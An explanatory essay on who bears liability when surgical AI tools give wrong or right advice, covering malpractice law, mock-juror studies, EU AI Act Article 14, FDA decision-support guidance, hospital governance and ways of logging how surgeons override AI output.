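A patient who consents to an operation with AI accepts its known risks, but not careless treatment. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that nobody is automatically liable for an injury that happens despite reasonable care if the surgeon had explained the risk beforehand. To win a malpractice claim, the patient generally has to show that the surgeon fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent practitioner of the same specialty would do in the same circumstances.

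This test applies to the surgeon's conduct, so the accuracy of the software's advice does not by itself determine whether a surgeon who followed it was negligent.

| AI's advice | What the surgeon does | Main question if the patient is injured |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Follows it | Would a reasonably competent surgeon have recognised the mistake? |
| Right | Rejects it | Would a reasonably competent surgeon have had grounds to disagree? |
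| Wrong | Rejects it | Was the surgeon's own choice reasonable? |
| Right | Follows it | Did the surgeon carry it out competently? |

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Surgeons who follow a flawed recommendation can be negligent if a reasonably prudent colleague would have seen that it was wrong. Hashimoto and colleagues report that courts have been reluctant to let doctors blame a tool. Judges have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software, because a doctor must independently verify critical information. But there is little formal precedent on AI, and a doctor has more time to check a printed guideline than a duct that AI has coloured on a screen during an operation.

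It is also unclear what a reasonably competent surgeon would notice. In Morais and colleagues' experiment with mock overlays, surgeons accepted about six in ten wrong suggestions. If surgeons did the same in real operations, one who cut the wrong duct could argue that most colleagues would have done so too. A court might accept this, leaving the patient to claim against the maker or the hospital. Or it might decide that a competent surgeon would have confirmed the critical view of safety first, however many colleagues skip that step. Common practice is usually persuasive evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive.

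Rejecting correct advice can be just as serious. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who misreads the anatomy, dismisses a correct AI finding that contradicts that reading, and cuts the common bile duct. The cut might be negligent even without AI, but the warning makes the case harder to defend because it gave the surgeon a reason to stop. A surgeon who looked again and told the team why the software seemed wrong would be in a better position than one who ignored the warning.

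The standard of care changes as ordinary practice changes. Most surgeons still seem to operate without AI, so leaving an overlay off is ordinary practice. If trials eventually show that overlays prevent bile duct injuries, and most hospitals buy them, a surgeon who leaves the overlay off or continues cutting after a warning might have to justify that choice. Surgeons who use the overlay would still have to check the anatomy, since a competent user knows that even a good tool can be wrong.

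There will probably be a period when some competent surgeons use the tool, others don't, and expert witnesses disagree about which practice is normal. If hospitals buy overlays because their competitors have them, using them could become customary, and surgeons may then come under legal pressure to use a tool that nobody has shown to reduce injuries.

### What mock jurors make of it

The evidence on how jurors judge these cases comes from outside surgery. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer. In it, 2,000 American adults read about a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI system's recommendation of either standard or non-standard care, and whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. Physicians who accepted a recommendation of standard care were blamed less than those who rejected it. But when the AI recommended non-standard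 care, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care were blamed no less than those who followed it.

The second result is surprising because giving standard care is the usual defence to a malpractice claim. Participants may have thought that a physician who overruled the AI had passed up a chance to avoid the harm.

A 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*, points to the same conclusion. Mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions of the case, but about 73% of jurors sided with the patient if an AI system had detected the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too.

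Reading a short description is very different from sitting through a trial, where jurors hear experts and deliberate together. Neither experiment involved a surgeon with a few seconds to decide. But if surgeons expect juries to react this way, they have a reason to follow an overlay they doubt, because a recording of a rejected warning would look bad in court. Fear of liability could weaken the check surgeons are supposed to provide.

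### Claims against the maker and the hospital

A patient may also have a claim against the company that made the software. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, a maker can be liable for a defective design, such as a coding error or biased training data, and for negligence if it failed to test the system properly. It can also be liable if the product does not perform as advertised.

Failure to warn is a separate ground for liability. If a company has never tested its overlay on badly inflamed gallbladders, it must tell the people who will use it. In much of the United States, the maker of a medical device fulfils this duty by warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. A good warning helps the surgeon avoid injuries, but it also strengthens the maker's defence. A manual that says "The overlay may be inaccurate; the surgeon must confirm all anatomy" does not help the surgeon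 recognise when the overlay is wrong, because the same warning applies to every operation.

The patient also has to prove that the defect caused the injury. If the surgeon would have cut the same duct without the overlay, its wrong colour may not have caused the injury. The parties in the TruDi lawsuits also dispute causation. The patient usually has no access to the software or its training data, so proof can be expensive. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It also requires courts to presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

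Hashimoto and colleagues write that a hospital could itself be negligent if it uses an unreliable system, or one that nobody has approved for the clinical setting. It could also breach its duty to provide safe equipment if it fails to install updates or keeps using a system that performs poorly. Who finally pays also depends on the hospital's contract with the supplier, which the surgeon may never have seen. In that contract, the supplier may disclaim liability or require the hospital to cover the supplier's losses.

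More than one party often contributes to an injury. Hashimoto and colleagues use the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each layer of protection has holes and harm occurs when the holes line up. In their example, two failures by the developer, two by the hospital and one by the surgeon lead to a bile duct injury. The surgeon's mistake comes last and is the easiest to see on the video.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act demands

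The EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated with the July 2026 amendments, lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The right-hand column applies them to surgery.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean in surgery |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | The surgeon knows how often the overlay misses a ureter and which model is running |
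| Remain aware of automation bias | The surgeon has practised on the tool's real mistakes |
| Interpret the output correctly | The surgeon knows whether uncoloured tissue is clear or merely unassessed |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The surgeon can hide the overlay and finish the operation without it |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The robot stops without leaving a half-closed clip on an artery |

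The article requires the maker to build in oversight measures, identify measures for the hospital to put in place, or do both. A maker therefore cannot comply merely by stating in the manual that the surgeon remains responsible. If a robot closes a clip faster than any surgeon can react, the maker would struggle to argue that a stop button makes oversight effective.

The article's weakness is that it has no measure of effectiveness. It requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and does not specify how quickly a surgeon must be able to stop a robot or what share of its errors the surgeon should catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal, since wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy in the trial described earlier. A maker could satisfy the wording by including a paragraph about automation bias, even if it had no effect on surgeons'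 decisions.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. With some exceptions for law enforcement and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. No such rule applies to surgery, but a hospital could ask a second surgeon to identify the cystic duct before the first one cuts it. However, two people looking at the same misleading picture may make the same mistake.

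These requirements will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the other postponed date, 2 December 2027, is for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. The industry had wanted a single set of rules for medical devices under existing device law. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that industrial AI won an exemption in the negotiations but medical devices did not.

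Older products may remain exempt from the new requirements for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that stand-alone systems already on the market by their deadline will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them. If surgical devices receive the same treatment, a hospital in 2029 could be using two overlays, only one of which has to meet Article 14.

### When the FDA relies on the clinician to check

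In the United States, a clinician's ability to check software can be a reason to regulate it less. Some decision-support software is legally not a medical device, and so falls outside the FDA's oversight of devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions that the software must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
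2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers identify the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, and the method behind its recommendations. They should also describe in plain language the data they used and the results of clinical validation. The output should show anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. A surgeon could then see, for example, that a risk calculator was based on few patients over 80, or that it had no kidney test result for this patient.

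Urgent decisions fail the fourth condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently, since they cannot adequately consider other information (reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026).

The guidance gives an example from lung transplantation. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after the operation, if the team uses it for planning. But software that predicts death during the operation from near real-time measurements, to prompt an immediate response, remains a device under FDA oversight.

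Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA moved its limit on urgent software from the third condition to the fourth but did not define how little time makes a decision urgent. Surgery has many borderline cases. A surgeon dissecting a gallbladder can often pause for a minute, but not if an artery starts to bleed.

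Surgical overlays are devices no matter how much time the surgeon has, because they analyse medical images and so do not meet the first condition for exemption. The FDA specifically mentions software that identifies normal or abnormal structures.

The fourth condition concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, not what they do with it. The FDA says that developers may sometimes need to test usability, but a developer could still provide an excellent explanation that busy surgeons never read. Reading it might not be enough either. The heart surgeons in Leon and colleagues' study could see each model's full answer and still seem to have overlooked flaws in it.

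### Does the surgeon absorb too much of the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 paper "Moral Crumple Zones" is the best-known criticism of this arrangement. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame, protecting the technology's reputation. One of her cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to manage a confusing situation. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had shaped both the situation and their ability to handle it.

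Tom Lawton and colleagues applied a similar argument to medicine in 2024, in "Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence". They fear that clinicians will draw liability away from AI as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. A clinician who only accepts or rejects the software's recommendation becomes a "sense check" with little understanding of how the software reached it, yet remains legally accountable for the decision.

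A surgeon cannot stop a clip that closes in half a second, or see that a navigation display is off by 3 mm when bone hides the anatomy. The FDA's reasoning about urgent decisions also supports the critics. If a clinician has no time to review the basis for a recommendation, it is hard to see how a court could fairly expect them to have verified it.

In principle, negligence law already protects a surgeon who could not have prevented the injury, because no reasonably competent colleague could have prevented it either, but the surgeon may still face years of litigation, a disciplinary inquiry and the guilt of having harmed someone. People judging the case afterwards also know which duct it was, so the mistake may look more obvious than it did at the time. The patient may receive no compensation if the surgeon was not negligent and the patient cannot prove a defect in the software.

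One argument against dividing responsibility among the surgeon, the hospital and the maker is that each may assume another has checked. A surgeon who alone must answer for the cut has a strong reason to look again. Many surgeons accept this role. Hashimoto and colleagues cite interview research in which surgeons generally saw themselves as the "captain of the ship".

Undivided responsibility also gives the patient a person to hold to account. Jacobs writes that a patient must understand before surgery who is accountable, and asks whether that would be the surgeon, the hospital, the manufacturer or the programmer. An injured patient should not have to investigate all four before anyone will explain what happened.

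The argument about attention is only partly convincing. Volunteers in Cho and colleagues' mock operating theatre inspected the images more often than volunteers in an office, but were hardly more accurate. People can look harder when they are held responsible, but this doesn't help if the image lacks the information they need.

The surgeon can be accountable to the patient without taking all the blame. The surgeon could owe the patient an explanation in every case but be liable only for mistakes that a competent colleague would have avoided. The hospital could compensate the patient first, then recover the money from the software's maker if the software was defective. The patient would still have one person to question and one organisation to claim from. Hospitals would resist this if their contracts prevented them from recovering anything, but they are better placed than a surgeon or a patient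 to negotiate those contracts.

### Testing the surgeon and the tool together

A hospital controls many of the conditions that determine whether a surgeon can catch an error. Hashimoto and colleagues recommend a governance committee that includes clinicians, AI experts and patients. They also suggest a chief health AI officer to assess new systems, monitor existing ones and withdraw those that perform badly. Departments often buy their own equipment, so without central oversight there may be nobody who knows which AI systems the hospital is using.

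The committee should first test the tool with the hospital's own surgeons and patients. A maker's accuracy figure describes the software alone and can hide an important weakness. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a system that identifies events in surgery with 98% accuracy but fails to detect bleeding behind smoke. The hospital needs to know whether its surgeons would notice that failure.

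Such a test requires many AI mistakes. If surgeons catch about 70% of wrong outputs, a hospital needs roughly 80 wrong outputs to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points. An AI that is wrong one time in 20 would have to produce about 1,600 outputs to make that many mistakes. The hospital could save time by collecting the AI's real mistakes from recorded operations and showing them to surgeons more often than they occur in surgery, but the surgeons would then probably be more alert than in the operating theatre.

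The hospital then has to decide who may use the tool, and for which patients. Certifying surgeons to use a tool does not ensure that they use it on suitable patients. Hashimoto and colleagues describe a certified clinician who uses a tool on a patient with ulcerative colitis, although it was trained on patients with Crohn's disease, a related but different bowel disease. They want developers to build in limits that prevent such use. They also warn that regulators have not evaluated general-purpose chatbots for clinical decisions, so a hospital needs a rule about those too.

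Someone should also check how surgeons use the tool from day to day. Hashimoto and colleagues compare this with the work of hospital pharmacists, who monitor whether doctors are using drugs appropriately. Small hospitals may not be able to afford to hire someone for this and will need help from specialty societies or larger hospitals.

### A log that shows whether the check works

A hospital learns little from counting overrides unless it also knows what the surgeon thought before seeing the AI's output and whether the surgeon or the AI was right. Suppose a hospital uses AI to choose the size of knee implants. Before each operation, the surgeon records a size, looks at the AI's choice and then settles on a final size. In this simplified example, only one size fits each knee, and when the surgeon and the AI are both wrong, they choose the same size. The figures for 1,000 operations are invented.

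| Surgeon's first judgement | AI output | Final decision | Outcome | Operations | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Fits | 850 | They agreed |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Fits | 30 | The surgeon caught the AI's mistake |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Does not fit | 20 | The AI misled the surgeon |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Fits | 35 | The AI corrected the surgeon |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Does not fit | 15 | The surgeon rejected good advice |
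| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Does not fit | 50 | Both made the same mistake |

Alone, the surgeon and the AI would each have been right 900 times. Together they were right 915 times, because the AI corrected the surgeon in 35 operations and misled the surgeon in 20. But the surgeon caught only 30 of the AI's 100 mistakes, so the surgeon's check on the AI works badly, even though the combined result is slightly better.

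A hospital that counted only overrides would find 45, of which 30 were correct, and might think oversight was working well. If it recorded the AI's output and the final decision but not the surgeon's first judgement, it would find 70 accepted mistakes without knowing why surgeons had accepted them. In 20 of these cases, the surgeon had been right at first and needed protection from the AI's suggestion. In the other 50, the surgeon and the AI had made the same mistake, so the hospital should look for another source of information, such as a better scan. If surgeons' recorded first judgements become less accurate over the years, the surgeons may be losing skill.

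Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, hospitals will have to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates for at least six months. These logs need not include what the surgeon thought beforehand, so the hospital would have to collect that itself. It should also record the software version, because an update can change the pattern of errors.

Overlays are harder to log than plans. If the surgeon names the cystic duct aloud before turning on the overlay, the hospital can save the audio with the video, but experts would still have to judge whether the surgeon or the overlay was right. The outcome alone is not a reliable way to tell, because a surgeon may misidentify a duct and realise it before cutting.

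Gitau, writing about laboratory diagnosis, recommends that clinicians explicitly confirm an AI recommendation before it enters the medical record, and that software make it easy to disagree. Confirmation creates a useful record, but it can also serve as evidence that the clinician approved a mistaken recommendation. If disagreeing requires a written explanation and agreeing takes one click, surgeons have an incentive to agree. Asking for a short reason in both cases, at least for a sample of decisions, would avoid this.

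### Reporting incidents and suspending a tool

Hospitals also need to learn from mistakes that injure nobody. In *The AI Adverse Event Problem Nobody Is Talking About* (Becker's Hospital Review), the heart surgeon Zain Khalpey describes a guide wire that met resistance although the navigation screen showed a clear path. He stopped and checked with live X-ray, which showed that the screen was wrong. He gives no details that would let anyone verify the story, but a count of injuries would miss an event like this.

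Khalpey wants a mandatory, confidential registry of AI incidents, modelled on CHIRP in Britain and ASRS in the United States, which let pilots report near misses without fear of punishment. Both of those systems rely on voluntary reports. A mandatory registry might collect more reports, but surgeons would have to trust it enough to describe their mistakes honestly. Confidentiality must not prevent injured patients from learning what happened to them. A registry could remove names from the reports it shares between hospitals, while patients kept the right to see their own records.

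A hospital should decide in advance what would make it suspend a tool. One serious injury after a wrong output could be enough to stop using it until someone has investigated. So could an untested update, or a log in which the AI misleads surgeons more often than it corrects them. The hospital should not wait for statistical certainty, which even a wide gap may not provide. In the invented log, the AI corrected 35 decisions and spoiled 20, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the AI helped and misled equally often.

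A hospital must also be able to suspend a tool in practice. If it has sold its conventional equipment, or its surgeons can no longer operate without the software, it will be tempted to keep using a tool it doubts. The hospital therefore needs to keep an alternative ready and give someone who does not depend on the tool the authority to switch it off.
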